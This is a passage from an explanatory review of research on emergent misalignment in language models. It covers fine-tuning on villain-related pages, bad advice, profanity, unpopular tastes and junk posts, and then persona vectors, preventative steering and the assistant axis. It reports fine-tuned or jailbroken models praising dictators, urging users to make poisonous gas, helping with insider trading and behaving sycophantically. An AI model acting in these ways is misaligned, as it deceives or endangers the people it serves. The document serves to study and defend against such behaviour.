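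They then tested whether the pages cause misalignment, using one feature each from Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Llama. For each feature, they took the top 50,000 pages and used language models to score each page for quality and harmful content, and to write a user question that the page could answer. They kept the best 1,000 question-and-page pairs. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then removed menus, adverts and other clutter, with instructions to preserve the original meaning and tone.

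For comparison, they had GPT-4o-mini write entirely new questions and answers, with each page serving only as inspiration. They also repeated both procedures with random pages. These are the results for the two Gemma models at the highest learning rate, with misaligned answers first and incoherent answers in brackets:

| 1,000 training pairs | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written, top pages | 2.3% (73%) | 4.6% (32%) |
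| Human-written, random pages | 3.8% (66%) | 1.7% (37%) |
| Synthetic, from top pages | 6.3% (16%) | 10.4% (10%) |
| Synthetic, from random pages | 3.8% (9%) | 4.0% (9%) |

The 4.6% was the highest misalignment rate for human-written pages in any of the three models, and a third of that model's answers were incoherent. Up to 83% of Llama's answers were incoherent. Training more gently on 500 pairs kept both Gemma models coherent, but fewer than 1% of their answers were misaligned. The researchers conclude that human-written pages don't reliably cause emergent misalignment, while synthetic pairs based on the same pages do.

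The table supports this less strongly than it first appears to. An answer has to make sense to count as misaligned, and human-written text led to many incoherent answers, which lowers its misalignment rates. Among coherent answers only, the top human-written pages led to about 9% misaligned in Gemma 2 and 7% in Gemma 3. Synthetic pairs from the top pages led to about 7% and 12%, so the advantage of synthetic text disappears in Gemma 2. But random human-written pages led to 11% in Gemma 2 and 3% in Gemma 3. Much of the harm from human-written text, at least in Gemma 2, therefore seems to come from general damage to the model and to have little to do with villains.

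The synthetic results are stronger evidence that content matters. In Gemma 3, pairs based on top pages caused more than twice as much misalignment as pairs based on random pages. The gap was smaller in Gemma 2. When results from both models and two learning rates were pooled, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.3 times as high with the top pages. Vetter and colleagues warn that the significance test treats the answers as independent, although each model gave 30 answers to each of only eight questions after a single training run. Of the individual comparisons in the table, only the one for Gemma 3 was statistically significant.

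The test also doesn't control for a difference in how the two sets of pages were selected. The researchers chose the top pages first by feature activation and then by a language model's score for harmful content, but they appear not to have filtered the random pages. The extra misalignment could therefore come from the second step, and a search for harmful content that ignored the features might have worked just as well. Applying the same scoring step to 50,000 random pages would settle this.

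The data transferred well between models, which does favour the features. Gemma 2 gave up to 10.8% misaligned answers on pairs based on the villain pages for Gemma 3's jailbreak persona, but at most 7.1% on pairs based on its own pages. Gemma 3 gave at most 5.8% on pairs based on Gemma 2's pages. The villain pages produced the more harmful data for both models, which suggests that a page's subject was more important than any match between the page and a particular model.

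### Attaching a character to the assistant

Vetter and colleagues suggest one interpretation of these results, that fine-tuning binds a character "formed in pre-training to the assistant role" instead of teaching the model a new one. The synthetic pairs would then only have to pick out a character the model already knows, which would explain why so few are enough.

Persona selection gives a reason to expect this. A fan page might describe a warlord who keeps his followers loyal by cutting them off from their families. A kind assistant could easily have written that description, so training on it provides little evidence that the assistant is a villain. Training on a conversation where a user asks how to keep a team loyal and the assistant recommends the same tactic provides much stronger evidence, because a kind assistant would almost never give that answer.

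The cleaned-up human pages also appeared as the assistant's answers to questions, so they had the right layout, but many of them may have lacked an assistant who recommends the harm. One sign of this is that the instructions for scoring harmful content include a sample passage in which a man makes his partner doubt her sanity, and rate it 6 out of 10 for misalignment although nothing in it endorses his behaviour. A story like that could pass the selection and still provide little information about the assistant's character.

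Another possibility is that models learn more easily from text in the style they already write. The study can't separate this effect from that of the question-and-answer format, so the researchers propose having people write the harmful answers.

Forums contain something close to this, since trolls give deliberately bad answers to real questions. Downvoted chemistry answers written by people caused broad misalignment in Zhang and colleagues' study, though Vetter and colleagues write that they know of no case in which fine-tuning on human data caused emergent misalignment. If the chemistry result holds up despite the doubts about its scoring, human phrasing does little to prevent misalignment when the text answers a question, and forum replies could be more dangerous than these blog and fandom pages.

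One finding fits the idea of binding less well. Bad advice made features for the model's identity as an assistant less active, and turning up one such feature in Llama cut misaligned answers after bad medical advice from 23% to 2%. If a villain had taken over the assistant's role, we might expect features for that role to stay active. But perhaps these features represent the familiar polite assistant rather than the job of answering questions, which would resolve the conflict.

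The study's evidence is weakest on where the features came from, as its authors acknowledge. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the four models trained on these pages, though they probably trained on similar ones. A page can also activate a feature without having helped create it. The harmful jailbreak persona could even come partly from post-training, in which developers often teach assistants to refuse requests of this kind. A direct test would be to add or remove such pages during pretraining and see whether the feature changes, but the researchers didn't have the computing budget for it.

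### Which bad advice matters most

The Bonn group compared whole sets of pages. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, has asked a finer question about fine-tuning data, which is how much each example contributes. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, worked mainly with a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model and three of OpenAI's sets of bad advice, on cars, careers and education. They estimated the influence of example m on a behaviour φ, here the tendency to give misaligned answers, with a standard formula:

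influence(m) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓₘ

The last term, ∇ℓₘ, describes how the loss on that example changes with the model's parameters. Training on the example moves the parameters in a direction that lowers this loss. H⁻¹ adjusts the direction for the curvature of the total loss, and ∇φ measures whether moving that way makes misaligned answers more likely. Calculating H exactly would take far too much computation, so the researchers used approximations. They then checked the estimates by removing examples and retraining, with 12 runs for each test.

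A model trained on all of the career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed that rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. When the model trained on only 5% of the examples, the rate ranged from 20% to 60%, depending on which examples the researchers chose. So even the least influential examples did some harm when the model trained on nothing else.

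Part of this reflects how well the model learned the task. A model trained on the least influential fifth of the data also gave bad advice less often on the original subject, with the rate falling from about 95% to just under 80%.

Harmfulness scores worked less well. WildGuard, a classifier for unsafe requests and replies, distinguished good advice from bad almost perfectly when the two were mixed. But when all the advice was bad, removing the fifth it rated most harmful did not significantly change the misalignment rate. Developers who rely on toxicity filters may therefore miss the text that most changes a model's character.

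It is unclear what makes an example influential. Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the advice on qualities such as subtlety, potential for harm and the user's vulnerability. Influential examples tended to be overconfident and clearly wrong, but the correlations were only moderate, and choosing examples by these ratings worked less well than choosing them by influence. OpenAI, by contrast, had found slightly more misalignment from subtly wrong advice than from obviously wrong advice.

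Which examples matter also depends on the model. All the Qwen and Llama models tested became misaligned when trained on the same data, but the correlations between different models' influence scores were mostly between 0.3 and 0.6 for car advice, and some were negative for the other two subjects. Scores from two runs of the same model were more strongly correlated, at 0.75 to 0.85. Removing examples from Olmo's training data based on another model's scores had less effect than removing them based on Olmo's own.

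This is compatible with the transfer between the two Gemma models. Pages about villains may produce more harmful training data than random pages for most models, while the ranking within a set of uniformly bad examples varies by model. If so, a developer could reuse a broad list of risky subjects, but would have to recalculate for each new model exactly which documents to remove.

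## Fine-tuning on profanity and other harmless breaches of manners

In experiments so far, nearly all the data that made models misaligned contained something harmful, such as insecure code or dangerous advice, but much forum text is only rude. If rudeness alone can change a model's character, a developer who removes hateful posts but keeps the swearing may still get a model with a worse character. In 2025, three people published small experiments on this question on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post. Each fine-tuned an assistant on answers that broke a convention of polite conversation but gave no harmful advice.

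### An encyclopedia that swears

For *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* (2025), the LessWrong user megasilverfist asked Llama 3.1 8B to "tell me about" topics taken from random Wikipedia article titles. Another model rewrote each answer with frequent swearwords, under instructions to keep the facts and advice the same. This model often added more than swearing, so it and a second model checked each rewrite against the original answer. They rejected any rewrite that was hostile to the reader, disparaged a culture or ethnic group, or added speculation. About 2,000 entries remained, and the 30 checked by hand were satisfactory.

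megasilverfist then fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on the rewrites and another on polite originals, and gave both the usual questions for emergent misalignment. The polite copy produced no malicious answers. The swearing copy had changed a great deal. When a user complained of boredom, it demanded to know what exactly was so boring, told the user in crude terms not to be a coward about it, and offered to help. As ruler of the world, it often chose policies well to the left of the mainstream, such as a global minimum wage and a near-total ban on fossil fuels, and justified them by their benefits to people. When offered a wish, it asked in one answer for a body, so that it could see the things it had been trained on, and in another for conversations about the television series Breaking Bad.

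A few answers were much worse. In one, the model spoke as someone hunting for a former sexual partner and demanded that the user find out where she lived. But megasilverfist thought all the answers were consistent with "the type of person who swears a lot", and that even the harmful ones resembled nasty behaviour by real people. Models trained on insecure code are more like cartoon villains, praising dictators and planning world domination.

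The persona selection model explains this difference quite well. A polite helper is very unlikely to write an accurate encyclopedia entry full of swearing, while a knowledgeable person who swears a lot is fairly likely to. But the entry is no more evidence of a villain than of a kind friend who swears. Fine-tuning should therefore shift weight towards people who swear in general, most of them harmless but some not. The filtering removed hostility from the training examples, but it couldn't remove whatever connection between swearing and hostility the model had learned in pretraining.

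megasilverfist also suggests a simpler possibility. Fine-tuning may only have made swearwords more likely, with each swearword then making a coarse continuation more likely. One could test this by giving the original model the start of a profane answer, up to and including the first swearword, and letting it continue. If it became just as coarse, the character would come mostly from the words already on the page, and fine-tuning would matter mainly because it put them there. Some support for this comes from models that nobody had fine-tuned. They avoided swearing even when told to imitate a sailor or a drill sergeant, but when told outright to swear, they also gave some misaligned answers.

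### How the judge treated swearing

In a first sample of 200 answers, megasilverfist noticed that the judge model gave low alignment scores to answers that seemed harmless apart from their profanity. One reply to the bored user, an enthusiastic, profane description of the seed vault on Svalbard, scored 10 out of 100. megasilverfist switched to a different judge and told it not to count profanity as misalignment if the message was helpful and harmless. In a check on 500 rows of the polite, accepted and rejected training texts, the new judge was less biased but still too harsh on answers with a gruff or sassy style.

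megasilverfist therefore read the 75 answers that the new judge had rated worst, and classed 10 of them as clearly malicious and 2 as selfish but not malicious. The other 63 were mostly crude, odd or muddled. The gruff offer to help with boredom scored 0, the same as the demand to track down the woman. So did a wish for a complete copy of an FBI file on the rock band The Doors.

This kind of error is worse than ordinary noise because it affects one model much more than the other. If m is the true share of malicious answers and f is the share of harmless answers that the judge wrongly marks as misaligned, then:

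measured rate = m + (1 − m) · f

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of a model's answers are malicious both before and after training on profanity. If the judge wrongly marks 10% of the harmless profane answers as malicious, but none of the polite ones, the measured rate would rise from 2% to 11.8%, although only the style had changed. Collecting more answers wouldn't fix this, since the judge would make the same mistake on those too.

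We can't work out the true rate for the profane model from the 75 answers. megasilverfist picked them for having the lowest scores, and would have missed any politely worded malice among the higher-scoring answers. The classification is also mostly one person's opinion, though relatives checked ten of the decisions. Still, the exercise shows that an automatic score for a profane model is nearly useless unless somebody reads the answers.

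Other work suggests that the problem isn't limited to this judge. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 judge models and found that apologetic wording alone could skew their preferences about which answers were safer by up to 98%. Swearing is a very different style from apology. Explaining the rules to a judge may not help much. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) found that 13 judges were generally unlikely to change their verdicts when given a definition of safety that differed from the one they had learned, which is roughly how this judge responded when told to ignore profanity. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) reports that linguistic style can also affect how consistent a judge's verdicts are.

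It would be better to score rudeness separately from other kinds of harm, as the benchmark from Domingues and colleagues does. It has one scale for abusive and toxic content and others for behaviours such as deception and dangerous content. They found that two fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on the usual eight questions typically differed by 0.28 on at least one behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that swears and a model that schemes could therefore easily get the same overall rate. If megasilverfist is right about the coarse character, a model trained on profanity should get much worse on abuse and only slightly worse on the rest.

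### Unpopular taste and toilet humour

Fine-tuning on unpopular aesthetic preferences had a larger measured effect than fine-tuning on profanity, and in a better-controlled experiment, even though such preferences have much less connection to hostility than swearing does. Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, had noticed that misaligned models tend to say they like art and music that most people dislike, and tested whether training a model on such preferences would make it misaligned. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the training conversations, in which a user asks an open question about taste and the assistant names an unpopular preference. In one example, which Li and colleagues reproduce, the assistant admits to liking out-of-tune recorder solos. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a dataset of this kind covering visual art, music, colours, architecture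 and atmosphere.

After fine-tuning on these conversations, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time. That is close to the 20% for GPT-4o after fine-tuning on insecure code, although the models differ. Woodruff also trained a model on popular tastes, expressed in the same situations and just as forcefully. It was much less misaligned than the model trained on unpopular tastes, so the cause isn't simply that the assistant has opinions. Milder wording and longer explanations didn't remove the effect of the unpopular tastes, and the results were similar in Qwen2.5-32B.

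But Woodruff started from preferences that misaligned models had already expressed, so the data could contain tastes especially typical of a bad character, and these may explain the result better than unpopularity itself. A list of unpopular tastes from another source would help to check this.

A commenter on Woodruff's post proposed training on the same tastes expressed sheepishly, to show whether the model is picking up an eccentric character or an edgy one who enjoys provoking people. Someone who names an unfashionable band with embarrassment probably just likes it, while someone who names it with a smirk probably wants a reaction and might well say they would invite Hitler to dinner, an answer that counts as misaligned. The mildly worded version of the data doesn't settle this, since a mild opinion can still be a provocation.

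Li and colleagues instead rewrote the conversations as programming tasks, in which the assistant wrote a function that returned the sentence about recorder solos. Across their models and datasets, the code versions caused about half as much misalignment as the original conversations. They also compared the directions in Qwen2.5-32B's activations that were associated with misalignment after different kinds of training. The direction from unpopular tastes was very similar to the one from bad medical advice, with a cosine similarity of 0.80, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. For the code version of the tastes, the similarity to medical advice was −0.12.

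Li and colleagues attribute the weaker effect of code to its distance from the conversational test questions. Under the persona account, the effect would be weaker because a function that returns a sentence is weak evidence of its writer's tastes. Both explanations predict the drop, so the result doesn't favour either. It does show that harmless opinions can shift a model in much the same direction as dangerous advice, provided that the assistant gives them as its own.

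Bostock (2025), in *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, tested an extreme version of the idea in an afternoon, partly as a joke. Claude wrote 200 questions with answers that were correct and harmless but scatological. For example, the assistant answers "Dog poo" when asked what one might find on a pavement, and recommends manure when asked how a farmer could improve crop yields. Bostock fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, on this data and collected 200 answers to each of the eight usual questions. Most were fine, but a few were harmful and unrelated to excrement. For instance, the model talked about hacking into government systems and encouraged a user to mix household cleaning products, which can produce poisonous gas. A control model trained on ordinary answers to the same questions gave harmful answers less often.

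The effect is small in small models. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, repeated both experiments on Llama 3.1 8B and found that 5.88% of coherent answers were misaligned after fine-tuning on the unpopular tastes and 4.52% after the scatological answers. Owain Evans, one of the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment, noted under Bostock's post that fine-tuning on entirely benign data can produce 1–2% on these questions. That leaves perhaps three or four percentage points due to the breach of manners. The choice of judge and exactly how the cut-off score is applied can change the rate by more than that. When Gupta and colleagues scored the same answers in different ways, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Woodruff's result on GPT-4.1 is considerably stronger evidence, because the rate is much higher and the popular tastes make a good control.

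### No longer a normal assistant

One commenter on Bostock's post offered an explanation for why training on true statements about manure could make a model more dangerous. The web is now full of conversations with AI assistants, so recent models learn in pretraining how such assistants normally talk. The fine-tuning data doesn't sound like them, which is strong evidence that the speaker isn't a normal assistant. But post-training has put so much weight on assistant-like characters that abandoning them would be a large change. Turning into an assistant that has gone wrong is a smaller change that still fits the data. This is the "evil version of ChatGPT" that people enjoy producing with jailbreaks and posting online.

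The commenter checked the first step by giving DeepSeek-V3.1's base model the openings of chats with named assistants. It continued them much as those assistants would, and one continuation mentioned red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) without being prompted to. The few dozen samples were casually generated and partly hand-picked, but they support the claim that a base model can already write like an assistant.

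A rival explanation in the same discussion is that any unusual training data weakens a model's safety training. This doesn't fit very well with results from models whose safety training was removed on purpose. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found that models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests don't show the same broad misalignment as models trained on insecure code, which typically still refuse explicitly harmful requests. Losing the tendency to refuse therefore seems to be a different change from developing a bad character.

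The size of the change could still matter. Bostock reported that the loss on the scatological data started at about 6 nats (units of −log P with the natural logarithm), compared with about 3 for the ordinary answers, and that both fell to about 1. On average, the original model had assigned each token of the scatological answers a probability about e³, or 20, times lower, so training had to change the model more to fit them. Another user rewrote the same answers in mystical language, describing the mess on the pavement and the person walking past as one awareness. That data started at about 7 nats but caused less misalignment. If only improbability mattered, it should have caused at least as much. The mystical answers seem to suggest a strange but gentle speaker, which fits the persona account better, although this was one informal run.

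The profanity experiment counts against the simplest form of the commenter's explanation. If every departure from normal assistant behaviour led to the same evil chatbot, the swearing model should have become evil too. It seems more likely that the training data determines which characters a model tends to play, and that the evil chatbot is only one of them. In support of this, megasilverfist later reported in *megasilverfist's shortform* that the activation directions from several misaligned models formed distinct clusters instead of one. But most of those directions came from a single training run each, and a commenter warned that runs differing only in their random seed can vary a lot.

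If this account is right, swearing harms a model's character because of who swears in the pretraining text, and removing rude text could make this harm worse. If a filter caught friendly swearing more reliably than hostile messages with only one or two swearwords, more of the remaining swearing would come from hostile speakers, and the model could learn a stronger connection between swearing and hostility. This is speculative, because none of these experiments varied the pretraining data.

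### Junk posts from X

All three experiments trained models on an assistant's answers, whereas forum text in pretraining mostly appears as documents with no assistant in them. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) came closer to pretraining in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*. They further trained four existing assistant models to predict the text of posts from Twitter (now X), then gave each a short round of instruction training to restore the question-and-answer format.

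They defined junk in two ways. The first used only length and popularity. Junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes combined, while control posts had more than 100 tokens and no reactions. Each of these datasets had only about 1.2 million tokens, which is tiny by pretraining standards. For the second definition, GPT-4o-mini sorted posts by quality, counting conspiracy theories, exaggerated claims and clickbait as junk. Its labels matched those of human annotators 76% of the time.

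These are the results for Llama 3 8B. The first two rows give scores on tests of science reasoning and of finding information in long texts, where higher is better. The other rows give scores on a multiple-choice personality test, where higher means more of the trait.

| | Original | Long, ignored posts | Short, popular posts | High-quality posts | Low-quality posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 | 76.6 | 67.7 |
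| Long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 | 93.8 | 86.2 |
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 | 25.8 | 46.1 |
| Narcissism | 33.5 | 21.9 | 47.0 | 24.2 | 20.9 |
| Machiavellianism | 17.8 | 23.7 | 33.0 | 28.5 | 26.1 |

The evidence of damage to reasoning is fairly convincing. The damage grew steadily as Xing and colleagues raised the share of short, popular posts. In 84% of the failures after training on those posts, the model had answered without any reasoning, as one might expect after practice on very short texts. But length doesn't explain all of the damage, because the gap in reasoning between junk and control was 16.6 points when they selected posts by popularity alone, compared with 10 points when they selected by length alone.

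The personality scores are much harder to interpret. Psychopathy rose from 2.2 to 75.7, but about half of that rise also occurred with the control posts, which were long and had received no reactions. Continued training on almost any tweets seems to have raised this score. Low-quality posts led to slightly less narcissism and Machiavellianism than high-quality ones did. A mixture of 80% low-quality and 20% high-quality posts gave a psychopathy score of 9.3, lower than either kind alone, so single scores may be very noisy.

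Confusion could also explain part of the rise. If half the options in a typical question count as the psychopathic choice, a model that picked at random would score about 50, so a damaged model could rise far above 2.2 without acquiring any particular character. A score of 75.7 is too high for random guessing under that assumption, so the short, popular posts probably did change something in the model's character, or at least in how it answers such questions. Xing and colleagues defend the test on the ground that the model has to choose what it would do in concrete situations instead of describing itself. Free-form answers with a check for coherence would still be more informative.

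In this study, selecting posts by popularity and length did more damage than selecting them by content. Posts on X become popular partly by provoking a reaction, much as replies keep a thread alive on an imageboard. A toxicity or quality score based only on a post's text doesn't measure that reaction, so a developer who relied on one might miss much of the harmful material.

The damage was also hard to undo. Xing and colleagues trained the model exposed to short, popular posts further on up to 50,000 instruction examples, with 4.8 times as many tokens as the posts, but its reasoning score was still 17.3 points below the original model's. They describe the work as a pilot study and leave open whether text from other platforms has the same effects.

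The closest follow-up so far seems to be *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026), which reuses the setup to test a method for choosing training data. The method picked 5,000 samples from a pool of 50,000 that was 90% junk, and 87.6% of its picks were good. This suggests developers can find the better text even when most of the pool is junk. However, the junk consisted of short fragments, excessive links and other web noise, not specifically popular posts. The tests covered prediction, long texts and science questions, but not personality.

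## Steering a model's persona by prompt and by activation

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, and the change can be hard to undo, as Xing and colleagues found after training models on popular posts from X. A developer can instead steer the model with a prompt that describes a character, or by adding a vector to its activations while it runs. Removing the prompt or vector restores the original behavior. Either method can make a polite assistant rude or mocking. Activation steering can also suppress such a character, so a developer who can use it to prevent trolling after training has less reason to filter forum text out of the corpus.

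### ChatGPT as "a bad person"

Researchers first steered personas with prompts. Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023), in *Toxicity in CHATGPT*, used the system prompt to give ChatGPT 90 personas, including dictators, journalists and a few characters with no biography, such as "a good person" and "a bad person". They told it to speak exactly like each persona, then usually asked it to say something bad about a country, religion, profession or other subject.

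Without a persona, ChatGPT answered 13% of these requests, with a mean toxicity score of 0.11. When playing "a bad person", it answered 97%, with a mean score of 0.62. When playing "a normal person", it scored only 0.14 but answered 38%, so merely playing a human seems to have weakened its tendency to refuse.

The scoring probably exaggerates the rise in toxicity. The researchers sampled five answers for each combination of persona and subject and used the most toxic one, so a persona that nearly always answers had more chances to produce something extreme. In a second test, they asked ChatGPT to continue sentences from Gehman and colleagues' collection and took only one sample per prompt. Mean toxicity still rose sharply, from 0.09 to 0.42.

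The words "a bad person" contain no opinions about any country or religion, so ChatGPT had to supply the contempt and the stereotypes itself. It also seems to have relied on what it had learned about real people, since an older OpenAI model's estimate of how likely each persona was to be "bad" had a correlation of 0.7 with that persona's toxicity. But the researchers told ChatGPT to imitate someone and then asked for something nasty, so the toxicity scores measure obedience as well as character, and they come from a March 2023 model.

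### How to build a persona vector

Toxicity scores measure what a model writes, and give little idea of how far its internal state has moved towards a character. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors, which can measure this. OpenAI found GPT-4o's toxic persona feature by searching through 2.1 million features, whereas a persona vector starts from a description of the trait. For mockery, the procedure would be roughly as follows:

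1. Describe the trait, and write one set of instructions to answer mockingly and another to answer sincerely.
2. Have the model answer the same questions under both. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* uses 20 questions and five phrasings of each instruction. One question asks what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash.
3. Have a judge model score the answers, and discard any that are incoherent or don't follow the instruction.
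4. Average the activations at one layer over each remaining answer, then over each set of answers, and subtract:

v = mean(h | mocking) − mean(h | sincere)

To monitor the trait, a developer can project a new activation onto this direction, as *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) does for its traits. Dividing by the vector's length keeps the numbers easy to compare:

s = ⟨h, v⟩ / ‖v‖

Suppose activations had two numbers instead of thousands, and averaged (5, 3) for mocking answers and (1, 0) for sincere ones. The persona vector is then the difference, (4, 3). Its length is 5, so its direction is (0.8, 0.6). The projection onto that direction is 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.8 for the average mocking answer and 0.8 for the average sincere one.

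Suppose the model thanks the poster from the rice thread for his courage, and its activation is (4, 2). The projection is 4.4, closer to the mocking average than to the sincere one, so a monitor would flag the reply. The developer could suppress the mockery by subtracting three units of the direction, which moves the activation to (1.6, 0.2) and the projection to 1.4. Developers can also use the projection to screen training data, and a good vector for mockery might catch the ironic thank-you that a toxicity filter would miss.

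The subtraction also picks up anything else that differs between the two sets. If the mocking answers were shorter, the second number might represent brevity. A sincere but very short answer at (1, 5) would then have a projection of 3.8, and the monitor would wrongly flag it.

### Traits that resist extraction

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tried to build vectors for 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Both models showed little sarcasm or impoliteness by default, but these traits were easy to amplify, as one would expect if post-training had left them available but unused.

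A vector for "evil" was harder to extract because gpt-oss-20b refused to write any examples when the word appeared in its instructions, leaving none to average. But a vector from a fine-tuned variant brought out the trait in the original model too, although some refusals remained in its written reasoning. Failing to extract a vector is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the character. Zeng and colleagues conclude that persona vectors are more informative as a probe of how a model organises its behaviour than as a way to control it.

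Strong steering damages the text, which is a problem when using it to control a model's persona. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that the coherence of Qwen2.5-7B's output fell sooner and more steeply when steering amplified a trait than when it suppressed one. This difference helps a developer who only wants to reduce trolling.

### Supplying a bad trait during training

Chen, Arditi and colleagues also proposed preventative steering, in which developers use a vector to push a model towards a bad trait during fine-tuning, then remove the vector. Fine-tuning changes the parameters to close the gap between what the model would write and what the data contains. If the vector already closes part of that gap, fine-tuning changes the parameters less.

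Suppose, with invented numbers, that the training answers correspond to a mockery projection of 6 and the model starts at 1. Ordinary fine-tuning would close the gap of 5 by changing the parameters, and the mockery would stay. If the developer instead adds five units of the vector during training, mockery no longer contributes to the error, but the model can still learn the rest of what the answers contain, such as facts about cars. When the developer removes the vector, the model drops back to 1. If the developer had added only three units, training would have changed the parameters to make up the other two, and the finished model would be at 3.

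Inoculation prompting applies the same idea through a prompt. Developers tell the model to show the bad trait during fine-tuning, then remove that instruction when the model is used. *Inoculation Prompting* found that only prompts with an appropriate meaning worked, and that the trait could still occasionally appear in the default assistant. The security-course version of the insecure code probably works similarly, since the request already explains why the code is vulnerable.

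The comparison closest to forum text is in *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned models in nine setups, each with data that showed a wanted and an unwanted trait together. In one, the wanted trait was writing in capitals and the unwanted one was hate speech. Inoculation prompting failed there because the model refused to produce hate speech even when told to, so the prompt didn't supply the trait. Preventative steering, which doesn't depend on the model obeying a prompt during fine-tuning, performed well in two of the three setups where prompts couldn't bring out the unwanted trait. The paper's own method worked in all three. It trains a small add-on to have the unwanted trait, attaches it during fine-tuning and then removes it. The loss at the start of fine-tuning was lower with the add-on attached, as expected if the add-on already supplies the trait.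 Across all nine setups, though, the results were too uncertain to show how much better the add-on is than preventative steering.

Preventative steering seems to do little harm to a model's general ability, but it can change other behaviour. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open models on data that showed either sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or hallucination (making things up). As they varied the steering strength, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by at most 2.1 percentage points for any combination of model and trait.

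The protection was only partial. Without steering, fine-tuning raised the judge's trait scores from 4–34% to 89–100%. With the strongest steering, the scores still reached 28–95%.

Refusals changed much more than general ability. With the hallucination data, steering cut the success rate of harmful requests from 61% to 22% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 72% to 4% in Qwen2.5-7B. The fine-tuning data had apparently weakened refusals, and steering may mostly have counteracted that damage. With the sycophancy data, the success rate in Llama rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. Tang and colleagues ran each condition only once, so this small rise could be noise. A developer who checked only MMLU would have missed even the large changes.

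Preventative steering could, in principle, let developers keep forum text in a corpus without the model taking on its manners. These experiments used only fine-tuning, whereas most forum text enters during pretraining. To use it there, a developer would need a vector for trolling early in pretraining, and would probably have to rebuild it as the model changed. That may be feasible, because *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* reports that some persona vectors form within the first 0.22% of pretraining. It's unclear whether a model protected this way would still learn to recognise a troll.

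### The assistant axis

A persona vector covers one trait. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped whole characters in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to see where the assistant persona lies among them. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they wrote 275 roles, five system prompts for each role, and 240 questions that different characters should answer differently. Each model gave 1,200 answers per role. They discarded answers in which the model hadn't taken on the role, then averaged the model's activations over the remaining answers.

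They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The main direction was very similar in all three models. It had evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end, and bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters at the other. The default assistant lay almost at the consultants' extreme. The assistant axis itself is a simpler difference that points in roughly the same direction:

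v = mean(h | default assistant) − mean(h | other characters)

The characters most like a forum troll are far from the assistant in the models' activations. On the main direction, the trickster is among the five most distant roles in Gemma and Qwen. In a direct comparison with the default assistant's activations, the fool was among the five least similar roles in Gemma and Llama, and the comedian was among the five in Qwen. The five least similar traits in Llama were edgy, petty, irreverent, sarcastic and flippant, which also describe a 4chan regular fairly well.

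But poets and hermits are also far from the assistant, so distance doesn't measure malice. An angel and a demon are about equally far away, although the demon gives harmful answers more often. When Lu and colleagues steered the models strongly away from the assistant, Llama and Gemma switched to mystical, theatrical prose, and Qwen often invented a human life with a birthplace and years of experience. None of them became a troll by default, so a model that leaves its usual persona apparently needs something else, such as a hostile thread, to turn it into one.

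More than one direction of this kind may be useful. *Many Are My Names* (2026) contrasts assistant answers with role-play in a similar way, but treats the result only as a measuring scale, not as a unique direction for the assistant.

### What makes a conversation drift

Lu and colleagues next measured the models' positions on the axis during conversations of up to 15 turns, with another model playing the user. Coding and writing tasks kept the models close to their default, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved them away from it. The messages that moved them furthest included emotional confessions, demands that the model describe its inner experience, and requests to write in a particular voice, one of which asked for something rougher and more ironic.

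The content of the latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in the model's next position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that position had moved since the previous answer. So the models seem mainly to respond to the current message, rather than drift further on their own. This fits Grok's behaviour in July 2025, when xAI had told it to match the tone of the post it was answering.

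Ordinary requests can also return a model to its assistant persona. In one conversation, a jailbreak made Qwen play a broker who helped with insider trading. After several practical questions, its activations returned to the assistant's usual range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs.

Coding may protect less against persona drift in longer sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organisations and found that some drifted substantially during long coding sessions, mostly in tone and how they described themselves. Some drifted almost immediately, while one hardly drifted at all. Context compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a session with a summary, didn't reliably reset the models.

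A model that has drifted from its assistant persona is more likely to give harmful answers. Lu and colleagues had Qwen play a role in one turn and asked it a harmful question in the next. The further its first answer was from that persona, the more often its second was harmful, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52.

### Limiting the drift

To keep a model near its default, Lu and colleagues set a minimum position on the axis, a method they call activation capping:

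h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

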